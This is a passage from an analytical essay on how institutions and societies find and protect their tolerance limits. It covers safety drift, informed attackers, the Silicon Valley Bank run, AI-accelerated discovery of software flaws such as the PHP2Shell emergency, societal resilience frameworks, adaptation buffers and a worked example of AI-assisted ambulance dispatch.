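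Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could hold back these pressures for long. He preferred to show people when they were near the boundary and train them to recover if they crossed it. His model has no units and cannot be used to calculate how fast an organisation drifts. It is also difficult to disprove, since a believer can say that any organisation without accidents has not drifted far enough yet. Commercial aviation is an awkward case for the model, because it shows that regulators and engineers can more than offset the pressures. Airlines have been under intense pressure to cut costs for decades, yet flying has become much safer, with the help of strict rules, better aircraft and systematic reporting of near misses.

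### What happens to spare capacity

Even an organisation that invests in a bigger margin may not keep it. David Woods, who studies graceful extensibility, or how systems stretch, calls this the law of stretched systems and credits the idea to Lawrence Hirschhorn. According to the law, every system operates at the edge of its capacity, and people soon use any improvement to do more work or to work faster. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, which shorten stopping distances on slippery roads. The two groups had about the same number of accidents because drivers with the better brakes drove more aggressively. The Swedish hospital managers similarly saw their extra beds fill up.

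In institutions, the mechanism is usually a budget. Suppose a hospital averaging 100 patients expands from 110 beds to 120, and a finance director sees 20 empty beds on an average day. Once ten more patients fill ten of those beds, the hospital is back to ten spare beds. By the square-root rule, it now needs slightly more than ten to be as safe as it was before the expansion.

This matters less when the institution can easily stop the extra work. Ukraine had repaired enough of its power plants by September 2025 to export 635 gigawatt-hours of electricity that month, a wartime record. When Russia intensified its attacks in October, exports dwindled, then stopped on 11 November. Exporting had earned money from the spare capacity while keeping it available for an emergency. Germany did something similar with nitrogen, which it needed for both fertiliser and explosives. As nitrogen output fell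 in 1944, Germany diverted supplies from farmers to keep making ammunition, until by the end of the year there was almost nothing left to divert. A hospital can postpone planned operations, but it cannot send home the seriously ill patients in its new beds.

The law of stretched systems is a generalisation from cases, and nobody has measured how quickly spare capacity disappears in different kinds of institution. Rules can also protect spare capacity. Grid operators normally have to keep enough generation in reserve to cover the sudden loss of their largest plant, even though the reserve looks wasteful on most days. A declared limit such as the UK's impact tolerance can also protect spare capacity, if supervisors recheck the margin after each expansion or round of savings.

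An attack can lower a limit overnight. The table compares the speeds of the other mechanisms in these cases.

| Mechanism | Direction | Typical speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvised effort | Up | Hours to weeks | Ukrainian crews usually repair drone damage within hours; Londoners found places to sleep within weeks of the first raids |
| Reorganization | Up | Weeks to about a year | German aircraft output recovered within a month or so of the heaviest raids; ball-bearing output took about a year |
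| New equipment | Up | Months to years | Ukraine had about 900 MW of small-scale generation running by March 2026; new import links will take about two years |
| Erosion | Down | Months to years, often unnoticed | Repeated switching wears out Ukraine's grid; ferry crews dropped safeguards one at a time; hospitals filled their extra beds |

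## What happens when an opponent looks for the limit

Accidents are unplanned, but an attacker studies the defence and then chooses how hard, where and when to strike. For example, Russia could wait until autumn to hit Ukraine's repaired power plants. An institution can therefore cope well with accidents for years and still fail at the first serious attack.

### Ten services, one of them weak

Suppose a bank runs ten services. Nine can withstand a load of 100 units, and the tenth only 20. If a power cut or a faulty cable puts a load of 50 on one service at random, it has a one in ten chance of hitting the weak one. An attacker who knows which service is weak will direct the same load at it every time.

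| Limits of the ten services | Average limit | Chance that a random load of 50 breaks a service | Chance that an informed attack of 50 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 20 | 92 | 10% | 100% |
| Nine at 200, one at 20 | 182 | 10% | 100% |
| Nine at 100, one at 60 | 96 | 0% | 0% |

Only the lowest limit matters against an informed attacker. Doubling the strength of the nine good services nearly doubles the average but protects nobody. Strengthening the weak one adds four points to the average and stops both the accident and the attack, at least until the attacker returns with a load of 61.

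Few attackers start out knowing where the weak service is, so they have to search. If the bank never notices them, they can try all ten services and will always find it. Now let *d* be the chance that the bank notices each attempt and shuts the attacker out before any damage. The weak service is equally likely to be first, second or tenth in the search, so the attacker's chance of success is

*P* = (1/10) × [(1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + … + (1 − *d*)¹⁰]

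With *d* at 20%, *P* is about 36%. With *d* at 50%, it is about 10%, no higher than for the accident. A bank that can't find its own weak service can still protect it by watching for people who are searching for it. But the search gets easier if attackers can make many attempts with little effort or from many places at once, because blocking one attempt no longer ends the search.

### Publishing a limit

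Publishing an institution's limit helps both defenders and attackers. The Bank of England has said that critical payments must go through by the end of the day, so banks and their suppliers can plan for the same deadline. An attacker learns from the same statement how long an outage must last to do serious harm.

Publishing how much disruption the public can tolerate gives an attacker a goal but no means of reaching it. A list of how many hours each bank needs to restore its ledger would help the attacker far more, because it would show which bank to hit. So there is a good case for publishing the public's tolerance but not each institution's breaking point. The Bank of England does roughly this when it publishes the general lessons of its cyber stress tests without each firm's results.

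Secrecy also has drawbacks. Firms that hide their weaknesses from each other can't discover that they all depend on the same backup, and a manager can use security as an excuse to hide poor work. If attackers can find the weak point by searching, secrecy mostly hides it from people who might help fix it.

### A run without an attacker

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023 without anyone attacking it. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day. By the morning of 10 March, the bank expected to pay out another $100 billion, which would have brought the total to roughly 85% of its deposits, and regulators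 closed it.

The international standard for such emergencies, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals expected in 30 days of stress:

liquid assets / expected net outflows over 30 days ≥ 100%

The expected outflow depends on the type of deposit. For business deposits above the insured amount, the American version assumes that 25% will leave within 30 days if customers use the account for daily operations such as payroll, and generally 40% otherwise. Spread evenly, 40% is about 1.3% a day. Silicon Valley Bank lost about 25% of its deposits in one day, nearly twenty times that pace. A bank with enough cash to pay out 40% of its deposits would have run out about a quarter of the way through the second day.

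The standard did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank because in 2019 American regulators had relaxed the rules for banks of its size that relied little on short-term market borrowing. The bank still had to run its own liquidity stress tests, and it failed them. The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 found that managers had changed the assumptions behind the bank's risk measures instead of fully dealing with the risks. The contractor at Nicoll Highway did something similar with the wall readings. The review estimated that under the older rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

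Meeting the standard would have forced Silicon Valley Bank to act sooner, but the bank still could not have covered withdrawals on that scale. Credit Suisse was subject to the standard and comfortably met it at the end of 2022, yet it needed a rescue nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, then its own supervisors for acting too slowly and too gently. It also concluded that social media, online banking and a closely connected group of customers may have permanently changed how fast a run can go. The Basel Committee, which sets the international standard, reported in October 2023 that the withdrawals had been far faster than in earlier crises. It planned further work on liquidity rules but did not change the standard at that point.

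Depositors' beliefs about Silicon Valley Bank's limit helped to determine it. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100 and can raise 40 at short notice, and its other assets would fetch much less than their full value in a quick sale. If customers expect withdrawals of 30, they know the bank can pay, and nobody needs to hurry. If a rumour raises the expected figure to 45, the bank's assets are unchanged, but anyone who waits may lose money, so everyone tries to be first and withdrawals rise to 100. At Silicon Valley Bank, about 94% of deposits were uninsured, so nearly all the money belonged to customers with a reason to hurry.

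Two days after the closure, the US government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against the full face value of their bonds. The offer let banks pay out more without selling bonds at a loss and gave depositors less reason to leave. Publishing a limit can also discourage a run. In May 2009 American regulators published stress test results for the 19 largest banks and named ten that needed more capital, $75 billion in all. Markets calmed, probably because the government had promised to supply any capital that investors would not. Without that promise, naming the ten banks might have started a run.

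### Cheaper attacks and hurried repairs

Unlike depositors, who find a bank's weakness by talking to each other, hackers have to search its software, which used to take skilled people a long time. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes to work out how an unfamiliar program operated, compared with around 12 hours for a human expert. Models from the same period also broke into two simulated company networks that no earlier model had got through. Nobody was defending those networks, so the tests don't show that the models could have attacked a well-run bank without getting caught. But the models had already done better than the institute projected, and the Bank of England's November report says that the most advanced AI has kept improving since July, notably AI agents and models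 that anyone can download.

Like the ten services, the July report says attackers have the advantage because they need only one overlooked weakness, while defenders must find, rank and fix many. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), a key risk is that attackers will find and use flaws faster than firms can respond. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that the regulators made the same point in November, when they published non-binding advice for firms.

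Defenders do have a head start, because the companies that make the best models restrict access to them or try to block harmful requests, though these safeguards are not fully reliable. According to the Bank's July report, downloadable models, whose safeguards are often easy to remove, are only four to eight months behind. A defender with early access can use that time to find a flaw before most attackers have an equally good tool. But if the repair takes a year, those attackers would have such a tool before the flaw is fixed.

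In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber risk. They ask boards to learn enough about the technology to decide what to spend on it. They say firms should fix more flaws, and faster, automating the work where they can, and be ready to do the same for flaws in suppliers' products and open-source software. They also suggest that firms consider automated defences, because people may be too slow to answer an AI-run attack, and expect them to recover quickly from attacks that succeed. The existing rules still apply, so a bank that has promised to restore payments within 24 hours keeps that limit. But it must plan for worse disruptions, because the Bank thinks frontier AI may make faster and more widespread ones plausible enough to include in firms' tests. According to Business Quarter, the Bank is also preparing an exercise in which the financial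 authorities must coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once.

Fixes can cause outages too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The Bank expects firms to install many more fixes, much faster, in all three futures it considers, including the one in which defenders stay ahead. If a firm installs ten fixes a month and each has a 1% chance of causing an outage, it can expect about one outage a year. With 200 fixes a month, it can expect two a month, unless it combines fixes or makes each one safer.

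More testing makes a fix safer but leaves the flaw open for longer. Suppose five days of testing cut the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and each day of delay carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in. If an outage and a break-in do equal harm, testing is worth it, because it removes 1.5 percentage points of risk and adds only 0.5. If attackers get faster and the daily risk rises to 1%, five days of testing add about 5 points, and the firm should install the fix at once. Faster attackers can therefore lead a careful firm to test less, even if they never attack it.

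### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind a large share of the world's websites, including those built with WordPress. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider take control of a server. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the more serious vulnerability back to 2024, when a developer fixing something else noticed signs of it but nobody could find a way to exploit it. The security team drew up several possible fixes, each with drawbacks such as breaking other people's software. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stopped and started for months. The foundation, which pays some of the developers, calls the delay a "structural failure" and says the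 team is moving towards majority decisions.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, working in an OpenAI programme to audit open-source software, showed that an attacker could use the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The repair became the top priority, and people worked on it through weekends. The fixes were two days from release when the flaws' identifiers began circulating online on the afternoon of 20 October. The team published the fixes at 13:40 UTC the next day, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The repair took 71 days from the August reports, well within the defenders' head start, but far more time had been lost in the two years before those reports.

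Some attackers started even earlier. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Once the fixes were out, other attackers knew where to look. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day. The maintainers could not have avoided this, because attackers can learn what was wrong from a fix to software that anyone can inspect, and website owners can't install a fix they haven't heard of.

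Some institutions preferred to switch some services off, including Japanese banks and airlines and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that Wikimedia took down supporting services and planned to restore them once it could install the fixes safely. A customer who can't make a payment is affected the same way whether a hacker or the bank stopped the service. A British bank that shut down its payments as a precaution would still be using up the hours in its impact tolerance. An attacker can therefore impose part of the load with a credible threat, without breaking in, and a false alarm can have the same effect.

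The break-ins came more slowly than officials had feared. Germany's cybersecurity agency said on 22 October that the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected. Experts quoted in Greig (2026), *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, said that most of the publicly available attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. By the afternoon of 26 October nobody had reported widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. Two security companies had withdrawn earlier reports of break-ins.

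A targeted attack had already happened. On 28 October the security company Dream described an intruder, possibly linked to China, who had been active three days earlier. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the intruder started with a list of about 19,000 security devices exposed to the internet, narrowed it by country and software version to 240, took control of 25, and then concentrated on three in a network affiliated with the US government. Dream found signs that AI had helped to write the tools. Twenty-five devices out of 19,000 is 0.13%, so an average across the whole list would have shown almost no damage, even though the 25 included the three the intruder wanted.

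Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins can't settle this, because either quick repairs and shutdowns or a harmless flaw could explain it. But many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, so attackers had plenty of unrepaired targets and still mostly failed. This suggests that the difficulty of the attack protected websites at least as much as the speed of the repairs. In the first days, nobody could know how long the attack would stay difficult, and one security start-up said it had built a working attack in less than a day.

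### How AI raises the defenders' limit

The PHP case is also evidence that AI can help defenders. Human developers had suspected the main flaw for two years without showing that it was dangerous. AI-assisted auditors demonstrated the danger within two weeks of starting work, and they told the maintainers first.

Other defenders have found many flaws. The Bank of England's July report notes that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, listed 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May 2026 update instead of the usual handful, and AI models had found most of them. AI did not introduce these flaws, and each repair leaves attackers one less way in.

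However, finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. By late May 2026 Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, but had reported only 1,596 of them, about 7%, to maintainers. Somebody has to check that each one is real, and maintainers have to write and test a repair. PHP's security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities between July and mid-October, while working through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision. During this period AI was raising the limit of PHP's software while also using up the time of the few people who could repair it.

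A mathematical proof can rule out many flaws at once. It can show, for example, that a program will not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Such proofs have been rare because they take so long to write. Specialists needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. AI models can now do some of this work, and a separate program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI.

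A proven limit is the closest thing in software to the fixed strength of a bone, but it holds only under the stated conditions. A proof for inputs up to a set size doesn't cover larger ones. It also won't stop an employee from giving a password to a caller who claims to be from IT. The proof applies to one version of the code, so engineers have to check it again when the code changes.

Even partial protection can help a great deal if it covers enough programs. Suppose a bank relies on 100 programs, each with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If proofs and repairs cut the chance for each program to 0.1%, the bank's overall risk falls to under 10%. If they protect only 50 of the programs completely, the overall risk is still 39%, and attackers will look among the other 50. Small firms, old systems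 and neglected open-source projects are likely to be left unprotected. The Bank of England notes that smaller firms have fewer specialists and less money for this work, although they often have simpler systems to defend.

### Measuring which side is gaining

Judging by the Bank's three futures, the number of flaws that firms know about but have not fixed is a better measure than the number of attacks or of flaws found. Millions of attacks on PHP failed, and a rise in flaws found can mean either that software is getting safer or that attackers have more to work with. The backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable in the Bank's most favourable future and rises sharply in its worst. In the middle one, large firms keep up, but a flaw at a shared supplier can still disrupt many of them at once, so regulators need figures for suppliers as well as for banks.

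Speed matters as much as the size of the backlog. For each serious flaw, researchers could compare the time until 90% of affected systems had installed the fix with the time until an attack worked reliably on ordinary systems. Defenders are gaining if the first time is falling faster than the second. Researchers should report figures for the slowest tenth of firms alongside the averages, because an informed attacker would target those firms.

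Nobody can count the flaws that remain undiscovered, but biologists have a method for estimating the number of fish in a lake that would give a rough figure. Two teams search the same software independently. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab*/*m*

If one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same, the estimated total is 100. The teams have found 80 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain to be found. If they had only 3 in common, the estimate would be 1,000, and repairing every flaw found so far would still leave about 890. Two teams using similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low, so one of them should use different methods. Repeating the exercise every few months would show whether repairs were removing flaws faster than new code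 added them.

Regulators could test more directly whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, using the exercises they already run on banks' live systems. They could give the testers and the bank's defenders the same AI model, repeat the test with neither side using AI, and compare how often and how quickly the testers got in. It would be hard to generalize from one bank, but results from several dozen would show which side gained more from that model. Regulators would need to repeat the comparison when a much better model came out.

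## Designing for society's resilience to AI

PHP's maintainers and Britain's banks each had particular systems to defend. Some researchers want to apply the same thinking to whole societies, which will have to withstand AI-assisted attacks, accidents, and failures of AI systems that people rely on. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from disaster research, in which societal resilience is the ability of groups of people to cope with outside shocks and pressures.

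A society has no single limit, because it faces many kinds of strain. A wave of AI-written scams, an epidemic caused by an engineered virus and a failed AI system at a power company would affect different people and institutions. Anyone designing for resilience therefore has to specify the shock. People's physical limits stay the same whatever the cause, since someone with diabetes can wait no longer for insulin after an AI-run cyberattack than after a flood.

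### Adapting society as well as restricting models

Much AI safety work focuses on controlling which models companies build, who can use them and which requests the models refuse. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that this approach becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks helpful uses along with harmful ones. They propose complementing it with societal adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent.

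The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which summarises the proposal, uses the example of a model that writes convincing emails to trick people out of their passwords. Laws and better detection can help stop criminals from sending these emails (avoidance), spam filters and public warnings can help stop the emails from working (defence), and compensation schemes can help limit the damage once they have worked (remedy).

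The effects of these measures multiply, as a made-up example shows. Criminals send a million emails a month, filters let through 10%, one reader in 1,000 gives up a password, and each victim loses £2,000. The total loss is £200,000 a month. AI then lets the criminals send ten times as many emails and fool readers twice as often, which raises the loss to £4 million. If better filters let through only 1%, the loss falls to £400,000. If banks also recover half the money, it returns to £200,000, even though the criminals still have the same AI and readers are still twice as easy to fool.

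The essay uses car safety as its precedent. Around 1970, seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving began to reduce road deaths, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. This is encouraging, but cars had already been common in rich countries for decades, and engineers were protecting a human body that had not changed. The essay acknowledges that AI is spreading faster than cars did, and into more areas of life.

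### How much evidence there is

The *International AI Safety Report* is a research review that more than 30 countries and international organisations support by nominating experts. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort resilience measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover from it, or adapt society for the next one. Against a cyberattack, for example, a hospital can require a second proof of identity at login, isolate infected computers while backup systems keep essential services running, restore its data from offline copies, and report the incident so that others can learn from it. Against an engineered disease, companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can trace contacts and stockpile medicines.

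Bengio and colleagues find that efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested. Most of their examples come from older risks that did not involve AI, and they find little concrete evidence of how well the measures work against AI. The lack of evidence matters more for a course that teaches people to spot fake videos, which may stop working when the fakes improve, than for an offline backup, which restores a hospital's records whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious software.

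Testing institutions one at a time can miss limits that come from their dependence on each other or on a shared resource, as with banks that share a backup supplier. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but delays on the roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights were still late.

The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

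In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed incident response and resilience among the subjects that need more research, and noted that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. It also recommended using the current generation of AI cyberthreats to prepare for the next. This form of incident learning will work to the extent that the next threats resemble the current ones.

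### Measuring a country's capacity

Gandhi and colleagues propose a way to measure how prepared a country is before a shock. They assess its coping capacity during the shock, its adaptive capacity for later ones, and its vulnerability, the background conditions that make harm more likely. Nobody can observe these directly, so assessors use indicators such as those in the table.

| | Cyber risk | Chemical and biological risk |
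|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Use of internet banking; number and severity of past attacks | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; activity of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Number of cybersecurity professionals; how widely people install software fixes | Stockpiles of medicines; capacity of emergency services; trained specialists |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; products designed to be secure from the start | Screening of DNA orders; long-term planning for health emergencies |

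When the framework was tried on Australia using public data, some of the indicators conflicted. Australia ranked fifth in the world for health system capacity in the Global Health Security Index, yet it had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It was in the top tier of an international cybersecurity ranking, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

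Gandhi and colleagues could recommend improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles, but they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no threshold for "enough" and no comparable scores for other countries. Their assessment also covers a single point in time, and some of the data was already several years old. They suggest that later versions could track the indicators over time.

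Comparing countries does not show how much preparation is enough, because even the best-prepared country may be unable to withstand a bad enough shock. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness, and both then suffered heavily from Covid-19. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues, a team that included some of the index's creators, adjusted for age and for undercounted deaths and found that countries with higher scores tended to lose fewer people. The index therefore had some value for predicting which countries would do better, but it did not measure how large an epidemic any of them could withstand.

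The framework measures capacity but does not identify a tolerance limit. Gandhi and colleagues came closer to identifying one when they considered defining vulnerability as the harm a shock would do if society did not respond meaningfully. They rejected this definition because it would be hard to measure.

Assessors can make an indicator part of a limit by adding information about the load. Suppose a country has 400 specialists who can clean up after a serious break-in, and each break-in occupies ten of them for two weeks. They can deal with 20 new break-ins a week, and if more keep arriving, the backlog will keep growing. A government could compare this limit with the number of break-ins it has now. If AI tools cut the work to one week, the limit would double to 40. The Australian trial had no count of such specialists and instead used the number of software developers on the website GitHub,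 1.8 million, few of whom are likely to have cleaned up after a break-in.

Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could adjust their safeguards to how resilient each country is. A company that runs a service on its own computers can do this by offering different versions in different countries. This doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, since people in the least prepared countries, and people who want to attack those countries, can get the same model as everyone else.

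### What companies add or take away

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company that supplies AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks, affects everyone else's resilience. The company makes society more vulnerable as more essential work depends on its agents. It adds to coping capacity by giving customers records of what an agent did and a way to stop it, and to adaptive capacity by testing its agents and disclosing what went wrong.

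Simons and colleagues turned these ideas into 16 indicators and applied them to Microsoft. They searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. The documents covered in detail keeping records of agents' actions, giving each agent an identity with limited permissions, testing before release, and security products. They contained much less about commitments that might cost the company money. The researchers found products that can block an agent's risky actions, but no commitment to an emergency shutdown and no promise to compensate people whom agents harm. Microsoft promised to review models in its highest risk category further, but did not promise to ban them.

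This trial measured what Microsoft says in public, so the company may do more than it discloses or less than it promises. Like the national version, the trial does not identify a tolerance limit, such as how many hospitals could lose the same company's agents at once before patients came to harm. For anyone who relies on learning from incidents, the most worrying finding is that incident disclosure was thin and inconsistent.

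### When AI replaces the staff

Rules on shifts and minimum staffing reflect human limits, which stop mattering for work that people no longer do. With enough computing power, an AI system can answer a thousand callers at four in the morning as well as it answers one at noon.

AI systems fail differently from people. Suppose a call centre needs 100 handlers on duty, and each is absent on 5% of days, independently of the others. At least 86 will turn up on all but about one day in twenty years. An AI system that works 99.9% of the time has a better average, but it answers no calls for nearly nine hours a year. People's absences are not always independent, because an epidemic can make many of them ill at once, but it rarely makes everyone unavailable at the same moment.

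Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace workers in critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. They are also concerned that a handful of companies supply the technology. If several utilities use the same model, one fault can affect them all. AI helps to run the power grid, while data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore shut down the AI that engineers use to restore power, leaving them unable to restart the grid unless they still know how to do so without AI.

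Losing manual skills has already caused trouble with an older technology. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) gives the example of COBOL, a programming language that many American government systems still use but few people now learn. When millions of people lost their jobs early in the Covid-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. The system's limit depended on people who had left years before, so a state that counted only its current staff would have underestimated both the danger and the remedy.

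Price also points out that merely expecting automation can reduce capacity. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Ten years later, that advice looks premature. If students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, a shortage can develop before AI is able to do the work.

Price therefore wants governments to preserve the skills of workers in essential occupations, as a kind of reserve. But the retired programmers had decades of practice, and a reservist who had trained once and never done the job would be less useful. AI may also make some reserves unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues note that it shows promise at converting old and vulnerable code into safer forms, so states could eventually stop needing to look for COBOL programmers. A reserve matters most where work must continue while the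 AI is out of action.

### The time available and the time needed

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should make the most of "adaptation buffers" instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. An adaptation buffer is the time from the first demonstration of an AI capability until it becomes widely accessible (*Helen Toner*, The Cognitive Revolution).

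The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly indicates how long the buffer is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so defenders may have more time there than the overall figures suggest.

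Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found that the gap reopens with each round of releases.

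The buffer for a particular danger can be longer or shorter than these lags. It starts earlier if a company demonstrates a capability before releasing the model. It ends earlier if criminals find a way around a closed model's safeguards, and later if they can't afford the computers to run a large open model.

The table shows how long some responses have taken.

| Response | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
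| Write a software fix | PHP, from the reports in August 2026 to the release | 71 days |
| Train staff | A nursing degree in Britain | 3 years |
| Pass a law | The European Union's AI Act, from the proposal in April 2021 until it came into force in August 2024 | 39 months |
| Change an industry's practice | UK rules on operational resilience, from the discussion paper in 2018 to the final deadline in 2025 | Nearly 7 years |
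| Buy a large public system | Britain's new radio network for emergency services, from the contracts in 2015 to the completion date expected in 2023 | About 14 years |

Of these, only the software fix fits into a 93-day buffer, leaving 22 days for everyone to install it. A buffer of six and a half months would leave about four months. The examples are not a representative sample, and the radio network is notorious for its delays. Governments can also move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the British parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, and hospitals added thousands of intensive care beds within weeks, but by then everyone could already see the emergency.

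If a response takes *r* months to put in place, and the buffer between a capability's first demonstration and its spread lasts *b* months, a government has to start *r* − *b* months before the demonstration to be ready in time. For staff who need three years of training and a buffer of six and a half months, that is about two and a half years. Nobody can know exactly what a model will be able to do that far ahead, so slow measures should be useful against many kinds of shock, as trained staff and offline backups are. Measures that take only weeks, such as a specific software fix, can wait until someone has demonstrated the danger.

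Institutions have more control over when they start to depend on AI than over when new models are released. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes how AI is disrupting the cycle of planning, procurement, testing and gradual introduction that operators used to follow. A water company can't delay the release of a Chinese open-weight model, but it can wait until it has a working fallback before letting AI control its pumps.

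### An ambulance service that uses AI

Gandhi and colleagues include the capacity of emergency services among their indicators. That capacity includes emergency medical dispatchers, who answer emergency calls, judge how urgent each one is, tell callers what to do and send ambulances. A hypothetical city receives 60 such calls in its busiest hour and 30 in an average hour. Each call lasts five minutes, and the city plans to let an AI system answer most of them.

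The city can base its standard for emergency calls on how long patients can survive. By a widely used estimate, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute without CPR or a defibrillator. This decline depends on how long the heart and brain can go without oxygen, which new software will not change. A dispatcher can talk a bystander through CPR while the ambulance is on its way. So the city requires that 99% of callers reach a person or a machine that can give CPR instructions within 30 seconds, even if the AI or its supplier fails. The 99% and 30-second thresholds are policy choices.

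The standard queueing formula shows that the city needs 11 people to meet this rule in the busiest hour without AI. With six people it could handle 72 calls an hour, more than it receives, but the average caller would wait almost three minutes. Suppose the city keeps only four people on duty once the AI takes over. If the AI fails for two hours at the busiest time, they can answer 48 calls an hour, and the queue grows by 12 an hour. After two hours, 24 people are waiting, and the next caller will wait half an hour.

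The city can use the rule to find this problem on paper and compare remedies. If seven former call handlers could log in from other jobs within ten minutes, the worst waits would disappear, but some callers would already have waited longer than 30 seconds. Sending calls to a neighbouring city would be quick enough if that city had spare staff and used a different AI supplier. A second AI system from another company might also work if it ran in a different data centre.

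The city needs to keep measuring what it can handle without AI, because that will change. Suppose 22 people could take calls at short notice, and 3% of them leave or lose the skill each month. If the city trains nobody, the number will fall to 11 in about 23 months, by the formula for how long a margin lasts. Training takes six months, so an annual count would leave enough time to act. Because a count does not show how well people would cope, the city could also switch off the AI for an hour on a quiet night, with a full team standing by, and time how quickly they answer. It should repeat the drill whenever it changes suppliers or installs a new version of the model.

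It should also measure what happens after the call, because the AI can answer more calls but cannot supply more ambulances. If half of the 60 calls need a crew for an hour, the city needs about 30 crews. If a more cautious AI sent an ambulance to 60% of callers, the city would need 36. With only 33 crews, some patients would still wait for an ambulance even if every call were answered immediately.

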